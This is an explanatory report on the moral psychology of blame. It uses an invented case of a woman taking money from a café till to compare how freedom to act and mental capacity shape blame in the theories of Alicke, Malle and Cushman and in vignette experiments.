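# Free Will, Freedom to Act and Mental Capacity in Ordinary Judgments of Moral Responsibility

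## What freedom to act, mental capacity and blame mean

Moral psychology studies, among other things, how ordinary people judge one another's conduct and decide that somebody deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers agree that blame is fair only if the person had the right sort of control over the act, which force or coercion would take away, and knew what he or she was doing. Experiments can test whether people with no philosophical training judge by similar conditions. One answer is that their blame depends on perceived freedom, meaning whether they think the wrongdoer was free to act otherwise, and not on mental capacity, meaning how able the wrongdoer's mind was. This answer makes two claims, that freedom matters and that capacity does not, and each needs its own evidence.

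Four versions of one case help distinguish the terms. A community café has an open till where visitors pay what they owe and take their own change. Dana takes $200 from it and leaves.

- The free case: Dana is a healthy adult and nobody is pressing her.
- The gunpoint case: Dana is a healthy adult, and a man is pointing a gun at her and telling her to take the money.
- The dementia case: nobody is pressing Dana, but she has severe dementia.
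- The double case: Dana has severe dementia and the man is pointing the gun at her.

### Blame, wrongness and punishment

Blame is a judgment that a particular person deserves moral criticism for a bad act or outcome. We blame Dana, whereas we judge the act of taking the money to be wrong. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) notes that a speaker can call something "just wrong" and decline to explain, but a speaker who blames a person owes some grounds. These are usually facts about that person, such as what she knew, what she meant to do and what she could have done instead. So if people care about freedom and capacity, these should affect whom they blame and how much.

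The two judgments differ whenever somebody has an excuse. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2013) describes an excuse as a case where the agent acts wrongly but is not to blame. The dementia case fits that description well, but the gunpoint case fits it less clearly. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) distinguishes excuses, in which a person admits the wrong but claims reduced control, from justifications, in which a person claims that the act was the most reasonable one available. Someone who thinks that $200 is a small price for a life may see nothing to excuse in the gunpoint case. Blame would then be low because Dana did the sensible thing, and her loss of freedom might have little to do with it. The same problem arises in any experiment that uses threats.

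Punishment is a further step, a judgment that the person should bear some penalty. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gives the example of two men who drive home drunk from the same bar in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other hits a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison, though their conduct seems equally wrong. Cushman then showed that in ordinary people's ratings, too, outcomes affect punishment more than wrongness, and that the same is true of blame. Whether harm occurred explained 3% of the variation in how wrong people found an act and 22% of the variation in how much they blamed the agent. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) reviewed such work in *Mental states* and likewise concluded that outcomes affect blame and punishment far more than wrongness. An experiment that measures only how wrong people find an act is therefore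 weak evidence about blame.

"Responsibility" is even more ambiguous. Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, lists causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral decisions and deserving blame among its meanings, and notes that researchers have almost abandoned the word for that reason. Many older studies used it, though. If participants read the dementia case and say that Dana is not "responsible", they may mean that she deserves no blame for the $200 or that she is not a competent moral agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* also draws this distinction. If participants mean the second, capacity would seem to matter to blame only because they were answering a question about capacity.

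### Freedom, constraint and determinism

Freedom of action is the perceived power, at the moment of acting, to choose among options, including not acting, without anything forcing the choice. In Dana's case, it concerns her choice at the till. Control of self-formation is separate and concerns how far she made the character she already had by then.

A constraint is anything that removes options or gives them very bad consequences. Some constraints remove control altogether. The John Templeton Foundation (2020) gives the example of a woman named Jan who shoves into other people during an unexpected seizure. The movement is involuntary, and blaming her would be strange. Most constraints are milder. Alicke remarks that a clerk facing a gun can still try to resist, and so can Dana at gunpoint, though the consequences could be terrible. Perceived freedom therefore comes in degrees, and a person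 under threat can still be seen as partly free.

Jan's seizure is a constraint that comes from inside her, and inner constraints are hard to tell from poor mental capacity. Mental capacity is a person's lasting ability to understand, reason, foresee and control conduct. The two differ mainly in how long they last. A seizure takes options away for a minute from someone whose mind may be sound the rest of the day, whereas severe dementia is there all the time. Addiction is hard to classify as either. Many philosophers have treated it as an irresistible desire, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people with addictions avoid drugs when a police officer is standing beside them, and that some forgo drugs for quite modest rewards. One could call addiction a constraint, an impaired ability or, as some theorists do, an ordinary choice.

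A constraint is also different from a cause. Determinism is the thesis that every event, including every choice, is fully caused by earlier events and the laws of nature. *Free will and responsibility* (Nahmias, 2012) defines it as the thesis that a description of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails its description at any other time. Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will, because nobody could have done otherwise or been the ultimate source of an act. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist in a deterministic world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, an early compatibilist, argued that an act is up to you when it comes about through your own choice and outside circumstances do not compel it. Modern compatibilists, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science,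 count coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges as constraints but deny that mere causation is one. If determinism is true, it is true in all four till cases, so it cannot explain why anybody would blame Dana more in one than in another. It is relevant here because some researchers describe deterministic worlds to participants, or try to weaken their general belief in free will, and then test whether they blame people less.

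### Three senses of "capacity"

The literature uses "capacity" for at least three things. The plainest is lasting mental ability, which severe dementia damages. Here, "mental capacity" and "capacity" alone both refer to this ability. Malle and colleagues include a version of it in their theory of blame. They call an agent morally eligible only if she can understand and remember norms and intentionally adjust her behavior to them. They write that people withhold or greatly reduce blame when an agent lacks those abilities because of illness or infancy.

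Choice capacity is an agent's perceived ability to choose. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016), in *This Isn't the Free Will Worth Looking For*, measured it with the question "Does [agent] have the capacity for choice?" Choice capacity mixes what a person is able to do with what the situation lets her do, although the question sounds like one about the mind. In another of their experiments, they altered choice capacity with two versions of a video. In one, a player decided for herself how much money to take from her partner, and in the other, a die roll decided. The die roll took the decision away from the player without changing her understanding or self-control. Choice capacity can therefore drop sharply while mental capacity stays the same.

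Capacity to prevent applies to unintended harm. Suppose Dana forgets to shut the till and a stranger empties it. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) propose that people then ask whether she should have prevented the loss and whether she could have. To have this capacity, she must have been able to foresee the loss and physically able to stop it. However intelligent Dana is, she lacks the capacity if she had no way of knowing that the till's catch was broken. She may have it despite being forgetful, if she could easily have shut the drawer.

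Freedom to choose is itself partly an ability. Nahmias defines free will as a set of capacities for choice and control over action, and adds that a free agent also needs opportunities to use them. People can have more or less of both the capacities and the opportunities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the alternative possibilities that incompatibilists demand as a "capacity to act otherwise". When discussing whether the gunman Whitman caused his own behavior, Martin and Cushman (2016) consider identifying him with his will, which they describe as one portion of his mental capacity. Alicke defines control in terms of freedom and lists cognitive deficits, poor impulse control and social pressure among the things that reduce it. According to a Brown University press release (2014), people ascribe free will by asking whether the actor had the "capacity to make an intentional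 and independent choice".

The contrast between freedom and capacity can therefore fail because of wording alone. If freedom means the ability to choose, it already includes a capacity, and "freedom matters, capacity does not" comes close to contradicting itself. The same ambiguity affects how results are interpreted. In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics*, a summary for general readers of experiments on human and robotic wrongdoers, reports that how much choice participants ascribed to an agent strongly predicted how much they blamed it. This supports the claim if choice is treated as a form of freedom, but counts against it if choice is treated as a capacity, as the phrase "capacity for choice" suggests. A fair test has to vary the agent's situation and mind independently, and ask about freedom and mental ability in separate questions.

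### The claim as a model

The four till cases do the first two of those things, and a simple equation describes what they could show:

blame = a + b(freedom) + c(capacity) + d(freedom × capacity)

Let freedom be 1 when there is no gun and 0 when there is one, and let capacity be 1 when Dana is healthy and 0 when she has dementia. Then *a* is the blame she gets in the double case. Removing the gun from the double case adds *b*, and restoring her mind instead adds *c*. The interaction, *d*, is the effect of freedom and capacity together beyond *b* + *c*. Blame in the free case is *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*.

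The claim that freedom, and not capacity, drives blame can be understood in at least three ways. The strictest is that capacity adds nothing once freedom is fixed, so *c* and *d* are near zero. A second is that freedom affects blame only when the person has capacity, but capacity alone brings little blame. A third is that capacity affects blame by changing how free the person seems, which statisticians call mediation. People would then blame Dana less when she has dementia than when she is healthy because she seems less free. The ratings in this table are imaginary, on a scale from 1 (no blame) to 7 (very much blame).

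| | Capacity adds nothing | Capacity is a gate | Capacity changes perceived freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free case | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Gunpoint case | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dementia case | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| Double case | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b, c, d | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 5 | 3, 1, 2 |

The gunpoint row is the same in every column. An experiment that compares only the free case with the gunpoint case can therefore support the claim that freedom matters, but however large the drop in blame, it has no bearing on the claim that capacity doesn't matter. To test the second claim, an experiment must compare the free case with the dementia case, where the strict reading requires no drop in blame at all.

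Blame ratings alone can't distinguish a gate from mediation, because mediation also produces 7, 2, 1, 1 if dementia is severe enough to make Dana seem wholly unfree. Researchers also have to ask participants how free she was. If capacity is a gate, participants can say that she was free, because nobody stopped her from walking away, and still hardly blame her. If capacity works through perceived freedom, ratings of freedom and blame should fall together.

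A study can find that capacity had no effect on blame after controlling for perceived freedom, even though dementia cut blame from 7 to 4. Suppose mediation is true and a researcher replaces the 0 or 1 for the gun with participants' own ratings of Dana's freedom. In the right-hand column, blame might be exactly 1 + 6 × perceived freedom, with perceived freedom at 1 in the free case, 1/6 at gunpoint, 1/2 with dementia and 0 in the double case. Perceived freedom then accounts for all the differences in blame, so *c* and *d* fall to zero, just as they do on the strict reading.

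All three readings could be wrong. Capacity and freedom might each add to blame separately, giving ratings of something like 7, 4, 4 and 1, with no interaction. Cushman's results are a reason to take this possibility seriously. Earlier theorists had held that blame requires both causing harm and intending it, which predicts large interactions, as a gate does. Cushman found that the effects mostly added up, and the two statistically significant interactions each accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation. An interaction can also be an artifact of the rating scale. The *d* of 2 in the right-hand column exists only because ratings cannot go below 1. The gun lowers Dana's rating by five points and dementia lowers it by three, but from 7 it can fall by only six.

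### How the experiments measure blame

Most of the evidence comes from vignettes, short stories in which researchers vary one or more details between groups. In one of Cushman's, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. The story has eight versions, which vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether the hand burns. Each participant read eight stories, all in different settings, and rated either how wrong the behavior was or how much blame the agent deserved. Because researchers assign the versions at random, any difference in average ratings beyond random noise must come from the difference in wording.

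A difference in blame need not come from the difference that the researcher had in mind. Participants who are told that Dana has severe dementia may also suppose that she thought the money was hers. In that case she did not steal on purpose, and they may blame her less because of that mistaken belief. A careful vignette therefore states what she knew and intended. Kupfer and colleagues warn more generally that vignettes are simple and easy to interpret, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, so people may rely less on inferences about a wrongdoer's mind outside the laboratory.

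Cohen's d, which is unrelated to the *d* in the model, is one measure of the size of a difference between two groups. It is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group. Monroe and colleagues asked people to rate their agreement with "I have free will" from 0 to 100. Those who had first read statements against free will averaged 66.8, and the rest averaged 82.6. The standard deviation was about 25 points, so d is 15.8/25, or roughly 0.64. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

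Eta squared is the share of all the variation in ratings that goes with a manipulated factor. Whether the player or the die chose the amount had an eta squared of .27 for blame, about a quarter of the variation. Partial eta squared leaves out the variation that goes with the other factors, so it tends to be higher, sometimes much higher. Actual harm accounted for 3% of the variation in Cushman's wrongness ratings, but its partial eta squared was .54. The two measures are easy to confuse when comparing papers. When researchers measure two things without manipulating either, they usually report r squared, the share of variation in one that the other predicts. Ascribed choice predicted blame with an r squared of .52 in the experiments that In-Mind describes. For comparison, scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, predict first-year grades with an r squared of .30.

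The part of the claim that says mental capacity has no effect needs special care with these numbers, because a small or noisy study will often miss an effect that exists. The confidence interval matters here because it gives the range of effects that the data leave open. If a study of mental capacity found a d of 0.05 with an interval from −0.15 to 0.25, it would be good evidence against a large effect but poor evidence against a small one.

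For their mediation analysis, Monroe and colleagues wrote stories about an assault in which something impaired the attacker's free will weakly, moderately, strongly or not at all. They first checked that the stories changed blame, then that they changed ratings of the attacker's capacity for choice. Finally, they used the stories and the choice ratings together in one equation to predict blame. The coefficient linking the stories to blame dropped from .80 to .35, so perceived choice accounted for much of the effect, but not all of it. Two things limit what such a result can prove. The researchers did not assign the choice ratings at random, so blame could also have influenced perceived choice. Alicke would expect this, since he holds that people who want to blame someone interpret the evidence to suit. Monroe and colleagues also describe free will as shorthand for choice and lack of constraint,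 so the stories partly varied the same thing that the ratings measured.

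## Three theories of blame: Alicke, Malle and Cushman

Most early psychological theories of blame were stage models, which list questions in the order a reasonable judge would ask them. In Fritz Heider's model (1958), the judge asks whether the person had any connection with the harm, then whether she caused it, whether she could have foreseen it, whether she intended it, and finally whether there were mitigating circumstances. In Kelly Shaver's model (1985), the judge considers causation first and then responsibility, which requires that the person acted knowingly and voluntarily. The judge assigns blame only after ruling out acceptable excuses and justifications. In Bernard Weiner's model (1995), the judge asks whether the person caused the harm and then how far she controlled it. Alicke reviews all three and complains that stage models prescribe how people should judge without explaining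 how they do judge. Shaver more or less conceded this, claiming only that people who depart from his stages are more likely to make errors.

Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, separates the question of what information people use when they judge from the question of what mental processes turn it into a judgment. The claim that blame depends on freedom and not on mental capacity answers the first question. Much of Alicke's disagreement with Malle and colleagues is about the second, especially whether the wish to blame distorts how people weigh the evidence. Despite that disagreement, both sides agree that capacity matters.

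### Blame as a judgment of control

Alicke's culpable control model divides a harmful event into what the person had in mind, what she did and what happened as a result. A different kind of control links each pair of these.

- Mind to behavior: did Dana choose to take the money, or did something compel her? He calls this volitional behavior control.
- Behavior to consequence: how much did her act contribute to the café's loss? This is causal control.
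- Mind to consequence: did she want the loss, and did it come about as she foresaw? This is volitional outcome control.

A person can have one kind of control and lack another. Alicke imagines a man who shoots at an enemy and hits the wall, but the noise frightens the enemy to death. The man chose to fire and caused the death he wanted, but he did not foresee how it would happen, so his control over the outcome was incomplete. In another example, a poisoner swaps a patient's medicine for poison, not knowing that the patient is allergic to the medicine and would have died of it anyway. The poisoner has less causal control because his act made no difference to whether the patient died. Alicke thinks people judge intention, foresight and causation by degrees, whereas many earlier theorists treated them as simply present or absent.

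Alicke defines control as the "freedom to effect desired behaviors and outcomes or to avoid undesired ones". This definition is broader than freedom of action because it includes control over results. Suppose a man carelessly drops a lit cigarette on some leaves and a stranger then spills gasoline on the fire. The man was entirely free not to drop the cigarette, but he had little control over how large the fire became.

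People have less control when something prevents them from doing what they would most like to do or from getting the result they expect. Alicke divides these constraints into capacity constraints and situational constraints. Capacity constraints are physical or psychological limits in the person. His examples include epilepsy, blindness, being unable to swim, failing to grasp moral distinctions, poor impulse control and depression. Situational constraints come from the circumstances. Some, such as provocation and compulsion, excuse the act, and others, such as self-defense or the need to avert a danger, justify it. His capacity constraints cover much more than mental capacity, since they include seizures and, in everyday life, might include a bad sense of direction that makes somebody miss an appointment.

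In Alicke's model, dementia and being held at gunpoint therefore both reduce blame by reducing control. The model partly supports the view that freedom drives blame, since control is a kind of freedom and blame rises with it. But mental capacity helps determine how much of that freedom a person has, so the model does not support the idea that people ignore capacity when they assign blame.

Two refinements affect the gunpoint case. The first concerns what the person would have done without the constraint. A pilot forced by a hijacker to make a dangerous landing would normally hate doing it, but a pilot who was secretly planning suicide might welcome the chance to crash. Both face the same threat, but Alicke says the suicidal pilot has more effective control. By the same logic, people should blame Dana more at gunpoint if they learn she had meant to rob the till that afternoon anyway. The second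 refinement, process control, concerns how the constraint arose. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, denies the duress defense to people who recklessly put themselves where threats were likely. Similarly, if Dana had joined the gunman's gang, her lack of options at the till would excuse her less. Process control also applies to incapacity, as when somebody brings on a mental disorder by taking drugs, but hardly anyone would think Dana chose to have dementia.

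Alicke departs from the stage models mainly by claiming that people seldom make these judgments calmly. They have quick emotional reactions, which he calls spontaneous evaluations, to the event and the people in it. Some are reactions to evidence, such as a cruel motive, and others to things that ought to be irrelevant, such as a person's race or looks. A negative reaction can raise blame directly. It can also lead to blame validation, in which people demand less evidence of control than usual, exaggerate the control they see or look for incriminating facts. In one of his experiments, participants thought that a speeding driver had done more to cause an accident if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present.

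Blame validation doesn't require strong feelings. Alicke adds that people prefer to explain events by human action rather than by circumstances, and that they interpret events to fit what they expect of the person. For example, a reputation for selfishness makes an ambiguous act look selfish. He concludes that blame is the default, and that people often make too little allowance for mitigating facts.

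Alicke also says the bias should be weak when the evidence is clear, because there is little to distort. His examples are an epileptic's loss of control in a seizure and the effect of Alzheimer's disease on thinking. He expects most people to recognize such incapacities even if they dislike the results. So a participant who dislikes Dana has more room to blame her for the $200 if she is slightly confused than if she has severe dementia. The mild case is therefore better for detecting blame validation, and the severe case is better for testing mental capacity with little interference from that bias.

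### The path model

Malle and colleagues also say that people ask questions in order, but they mean this as a description of what ordinary people do. The process starts when somebody notices an event that violates a norm, such as money going missing from a till. If no person or group caused the event, people may be upset, but they have nobody to blame. If somebody did cause it, they ask whether the person did so intentionally. For an intentional act, they consider the person's reasons. Good reasons justify the act and keep blame low, while bad ones bring the most blame. For an unintentional event, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether the person could have.

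The last of those questions concerns the capacity to prevent, which replaces Weiner's criterion that blame depends on whether the person could control the cause of a bad outcome. Malle and colleagues object to Weiner's criterion with the case of Jesse, who mentions at a party that his 80-year-old father is in perfect health. Gina, whose own father has just died at 80, becomes very sad. Jesse could control what he said, and his remark caused her sadness, but few people would blame him, because he did not know about her father and so could not have prevented her sadness.

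People need not go through every step one at a time. Someone who sees a teenager bump into a stranger, hold a wallet for a moment and run off can tell at once that the theft was intentional and done for a poor reason. The order is a default that can be observed when information is missing.

The path model treats coercion as one possible reason for acting and has no step in which observers judge whether the person was free. Malle and colleagues give the example of a man who points a gun at a gas station cashier before a police officer overpowers him. They write that observers already know the man meant to rob the place but still have to consider why. Somebody may have coerced him, or he may have hoped to pay his sick wife's medical bills. In the model, the threat and the medical bills are both reasons that may or may not be good enough.

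An experiment could test this. Suppose nobody threatens Dana, and she takes the $200 to buy medicine for a stranger who will die without it. She is free to leave the money, but she has an excellent reason to take it. If people blamed her as little as when she is held at gunpoint, but rated her as much freer, then the low blame in the gunpoint case might also be due to her reason rather than her loss of freedom. Alicke could also explain low blame in the medicine case, but only because he counts moral necessity as a constraint on control.

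Mental capacity enters the path model much earlier than reasons do. Under the heading of agent causality, Malle and colleagues say that a person can be blamed only if she caused the event and is morally eligible, which requires the ability to understand norms and adjust to them. The norm at issue must also apply to someone with her role or identity. Eligibility can be partial, as in their example of a 12-year-old murderer.

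The requirement of moral eligibility applies to both branches of the model, because people settle it before they choose between them. This is easy to miss because "capacity" appears in the diagram only on the branch for unintentional events, where it means the capacity to prevent. Dana takes the money on purpose, so a reader might wrongly infer that people never consider her capacity. The requirement also fits the authors' view that people blame in order to regulate behavior, often by giving the offender reasons to act differently next time. There is little point in giving reasons to somebody who can't understand or remember them.

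Most of the direct evidence for the model concerns the order of the questions. In one set of experiments, participants read about norm violations and tried to work out who or what was to blame. Some could ask for whatever information they liked. Those who knew only that something bad had happened mainly asked about its cause. Once they knew that a person had caused it, they mainly asked whether she had meant to, and once they knew that she had, they asked about her reasons. Unintentional events fit the model less neatly, since participants often asked about prevention but also about background details and other people who might have been involved.

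Other participants accepted or declined offers of particular types of information. They were quickest and most likely to accept the type that came next in the model, even when they had only two seconds to decide. The two-second result suggests that people don't need slow, deliberate reasoning to follow the order. Guglielmo and Malle later published this work in *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame* (2017).

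Another test used the split between the two branches. Participants read, for example, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident, and rated how much he was to blame. They then learned either whether he could have prevented the injury, which fits an accident, or his reason for causing it, which implies that he did it on purpose. They were slower to revise their ratings when the new fact moved them to the other branch. Surprise alone doesn't explain the delay, since participants were still slower in a follow-up study in which such switches were far more common.

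Malle and colleagues have good evidence that people look for causes before intentions and for intentions before reasons. This evidence concerns only the order in which people seek information. They might ask about reasons third and still give them more weight than anything else. The tests also do not show that people check moral eligibility first, because they covered only causality, intentionality, reasons and preventability. The same method could test whether people do. If the path model is right, participants who learn at the start that the thief has severe dementia should lose interest in why she took the money.

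Malle and colleagues disagree with Alicke about how closely blame follows the evidence. They accept that people can be wrong or biased, but they think that having to justify blame publicly keeps private judgments close to the evidence. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later account of the path model, likewise describes communities as setting standards of evidence for blame. In four of their studies, people lowered blame after mitigating news as readily as they raised it after aggravating news. This would be unexpected if blame were a default that people are reluctant to give up.

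### Wrongness, blame and causing harm

Cushman instead asked why people can judge two acts equally wrong and still blame one agent more. He varied belief, desire and harm in the story of Jenny the welder and in seven other settings, which gave 64 stories, and put each question to a separate group of 160 people. In a later experiment the harm always occurred, and Cushman varied whether the agent caused it. For instance, Jenny's partner might let go of the metal in time and then burn himself on another piece. The table gives the percentage of the variation in ratings associated with each factor. Interactions and random error make up the rest.

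| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harm occurs or does not* | | | |
| How wrong? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| How impermissible? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much punishment? | 38 | 30 | 20 |
| *Harm occurs; agent causes it or does not* | | | |
| How wrong? | 64 | 18 | 6 |
| How much blame? | 25 | 3 | 56 |
| How much punishment? | 36 | 10 | 36 |

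These percentages are larger than they would be for individual ratings because Cushman first averaged at least ten people's ratings of each story, which removes much of the disagreement between people. The rows can still be compared fairly because he treated every question the same way. Harm affected judgments of blame much more than judgments of wrongness, and it mattered most when it was certain to happen and the only doubt was whether the agent had caused it.

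In the later experiment, people gave less blame to an agent who tried and failed to hurt somebody if the victim then came to the same harm in another way than if the victim escaped unhurt, even though the attempt was equally wicked in both cases. Cushman called this blame blocking and tested it again with a story about two runners. Brown believes that his rival Smith is fatally allergic to poppy seeds and sprinkles some on Smith's salad. Smith is not allergic to them. In one version he is unharmed, and in the other he dies because the salad already contained hazelnuts, to which he is allergic. When Smith died, 34.5% of participants gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% when Smith was unharmed. In a second sample the figures were 45% and 16%.

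To explain this, Cushman proposed that people judge by two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an act and examine what the agent believed and wanted. The second process alone produces judgments of wrongness, while both contribute to judgments of blame and punishment. If Smith dies, people look for the cause and find the hazelnuts, and some let Brown off without considering what he was trying to do. If nobody dies, there is no cause to look for, so they judge him by his intentions.

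Cushman suggested that the first process develops earlier in childhood and that adults never lose it. But children and adults differ only in degree. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite some evidence that preschoolers and even infants are sensitive to intent, and that adults stay sensitive to outcomes.

Malle and colleagues think blame blocking has a simpler explanation. In their view, when Jenny's partner burns himself on another piece of metal, participants are rating two events together, Jenny's attempt and an injury she didn't cause. She deserves much blame for the attempt and none for the injury, and people average the two. The story of the runners is a problem for this account, because averaging should make most people a little more lenient toward Brown. Instead, more people gave him no prison time, and those who did punish him were about as harsh in both versions. But Cushman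 cautions that this pattern comes from a single pair of stories and depends partly on finding no difference. The study also measured prison time rather than blame.

There is little doubt that outcomes affect blame. In a vignette described by Nobes et al. (2023), participants think a character named Garmess deserves more blame if a man named Drake turns out to have been an innocent family friend, though nothing else in the story changes. Researchers disagree about why. A bad outcome can make people think worse of the agent's state of mind, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference". Malle and colleagues similarly note that an accidental harm shows that the agent's belief was false, so people may suspect that she didn't check it. That could explain some of the extra blame for Jenny when she burns her partner by accident, but it can't explain why people blame her more for a successful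 attack than for a failed one, because in the successful attack her belief was true.

The main limitation of Cushman's study for this report is that he varied neither freedom nor capacity. Jenny is not threatened or mentally impaired in any version. In *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, Cushman (2015) analyzed intentional action as a series of causal relations between mental states, actions and the world, which resembles Alicke's three links. A threat or an illness could presumably weaken one of those relations, but his 2008 results cannot show whether people see it that way or how much less they would blame the person.

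### Predictions for the four till cases

The predictions in this table assume that Dana takes the money on purpose in every case and that participants have no special reason to dislike her. The last column uses only the factors that Cushman varied in 2008.

| | Alicke | Malle and colleagues | Cushman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free case | High blame: full control | High blame: intentional, with no good reason | High blame: she knowingly causes the loss |
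| Gunpoint case | Lower: a situational constraint reduces control | Low: the threat is a good reason | No clear drop: same belief, same cause |
| Dementia case | Lower: a capacity constraint reduces control | Little or none: she is not morally eligible | Drops only if her beliefs differ |
| Double case | Lowest: both constraints apply | Little or none, with or without the gun | Drops only if her beliefs differ |

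In Cushman's theory, belief, desire and causation give no firm reason to expect less blame at gunpoint. Dana still knows that the café will lose $200, and she still causes the loss. Whether she wants the café to lose money is unclear even in the free case, where she may care only about having it herself. Almost anybody would expect less blame at gunpoint, so the theory needs an addition. The obvious one is that people see the gunman as the cause of the loss, though Dana took the money herself. Martin and Cushman later studied wrongdoers who had no choice.

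Dementia raises a similar problem. If Dana's illness makes her think the money is hers, Cushman's results imply a large drop in both wrongness and blame, since belief had the largest effect on each. If she knows it belongs to the café, nothing in the 2008 account reduces her blame. His theory is therefore the most favorable of the three to the idea that capacity doesn't matter in itself, but it is no more favorable than the others to the idea that freedom does.

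The path model corresponds to the reading in which capacity is a gate. If Dana has severe dementia, she fails the test of moral eligibility, so blame is low with or without the gun. Alicke's model is closer to the reading in which capacity affects blame by changing perceived freedom, at least if freedom means control in his sense. Removing the gun should then raise blame for a person with dementia to the extent that it restores her control.

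Blame ratings alone cannot distinguish a gate from mediation when the dementia is severe. Mild dementia would not help much, because Dana would then be partly eligible for blame and the gun should matter in the path model as well. Researchers would therefore also have to ask about her control.

The result could depend on whether the question asks about freedom or control. Participants may well say that a woman with dementia, alone at the till, was free to leave the money but not in control of herself. A researcher who asked only about freedom would then find that blame fell while perceived freedom did not, and might count that against Alicke, whereas one who asked about control might find that it fell along with blame. These findings would not conflict, because Alicke's concept of control includes things that most people would not call freedom.

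Alicke's theory and that of Malle and colleagues both predict less blame in the dementia case than in the free case, but the strict reading of the claim rules out this reduction. If participants understood that the woman was severely impaired and still blamed her just as much, that would be hard to reconcile with either theory, and with Cushman's too unless they also thought she knew whose money it was.

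## Experiments that take away the wrongdoer's choice

Most theorists accept that freedom affects blame. Alam and Gill (2026), in *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, write that all accounts of blame treat a wrongdoer's degree of free will as relevant, along with intentions, reasons and justifications. Experiments that test this usually describe a sane adult and vary what that person can do, like the comparison between Dana in the free case and Dana at gunpoint. With one exception, they don't vary the person's mental capacity, so they test only whether freedom matters. Their results are hard to interpret because taking away someone's options usually changes other things, such as what she intends or whether the act is wrong.

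### Killing at gunpoint

In *Identification, situational constraint, and social cognition*, Woolfolk, Doris and Darley (2005) asked whether people still hold a man responsible for doing what others force him to do if he wanted to do it anyway. In their story, Bill discovers on holiday that his wife is having an affair with his friend Frank. On the flight home, hijackers hand Bill a pistol and order him to shoot Frank, and he does.

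In half the versions, Bill has already decided to kill Frank and feels no reluctance. In the others, he has decided to forgive the couple, and the order horrifies him. The researchers call the first attitude "identification" with the act. They also varied how constrained Bill is. Under high constraint, he faces eight hijackers, has four machine guns pointed at him, and learns that if he refuses, he, Frank and ten other passengers will die. Under moderate constraint, he faces three nervous hijackers, troops have surrounded the plane, and he thinks he could stall or shoot a hijacker instead.

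Seventy-two students in philosophy classes each read one version and rated their agreement with "Bill is responsible for Frank's death" from 1 to 7. Four other questions, including whether Bill was to blame and whether he acted properly, made up a blameworthiness scale. Constraint and identification affected both measures. For blameworthiness, partial eta squared calculated from the published statistics is about .14 for constraint and .15 for identification.

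Some philosophers objected that Bill could still have refused, even with machine guns pointing at him, so a second experiment, with 48 students, added a version in which the hijackers inject him with a fictional drug that makes people obey. He watches his hand raise the pistol and has no sense of moving it. In a third experiment, another 48 students rated how free Bill was in versions that did not say what he wanted, including one in which he buys a gun and shoots Frank without any hijackers. The table gives average ratings from all three experiments.

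| | No constraint | Moderate | High | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill was free to do otherwise | 6.63 | 5.21 | 3.08 | 1.98 |
| Responsible, wishes not varied | 6.44 | – | – | – |
| Responsible, wants to kill Frank | – | 5.49 | 4.81 | 3.25 |
| Responsible, does not want to | – | 4.38 | 3.11 | 2.25 |

Perceived freedom and responsibility fall together, as expected if freedom matters. But at every level of constraint, Bill's responsibility rating is at least a point higher when he wants to kill Frank, which shouldn't happen if only freedom mattered. Students even rated the drugged Bill who wanted Frank dead slightly more responsible (3.25) than the reluctant Bill surrounded by machine guns (3.11), although they thought the drugged Bill was much less free. So freedom is at most one of the things that affect these judgments.

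There are two possible objections to this conclusion. First, students may have seen the willing Bill as freer. Alicke's example of the suicidal pilot suggests he would expect something like this, and the third experiment can't settle whether they did because its stories left out Bill's wishes. Second, students may have been partly blaming Bill for wanting Frank dead, which nobody forced him to do. Woolfolk and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it is plausible because the willing Bill had planned a murder before he boarded the plane.

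The effect of constraint is also ambiguous. Under high constraint, refusing would not save Frank and would kill eleven other people, including Bill. Someone could therefore think that Bill is justified in shooting Frank and needs no excuse. Under moderate constraint, Bill has better options, so shooting Frank is a worse act as well as a freer one. The drug avoids this problem but creates another, because a man who watches his own hand move is hardly acting on purpose. The second experiment also had only about eight students per version, and the difference in responsibility between moderate and high constraint was not statistically significant.

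### Letting a die decide

Monroe and colleagues removed choice in a less dramatic setting. In their video, either a player or the roll of a die determines how much of her partner's money she takes. They recruited 200 students and excluded nine who knew somebody in the video. The other 191 all saw the player get $10, all her partner had. In the die version, she was to take nothing on a roll of 1 or 2, $5 on 3 or 4, and $10 on 5 or 6. Students then rated how much she was to blame from 0 to 8 and could fine her up to $20.

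The player got much more blame when she had a choice. Eta squared was .27 for blame (confidence interval .16 to .36) and .16 for punishment (.07 to .25). These equal Cohen's d values of about 1.2 and 0.9, which are large. Some of the students had first read statements against free will, and this made no significant difference to either rating.

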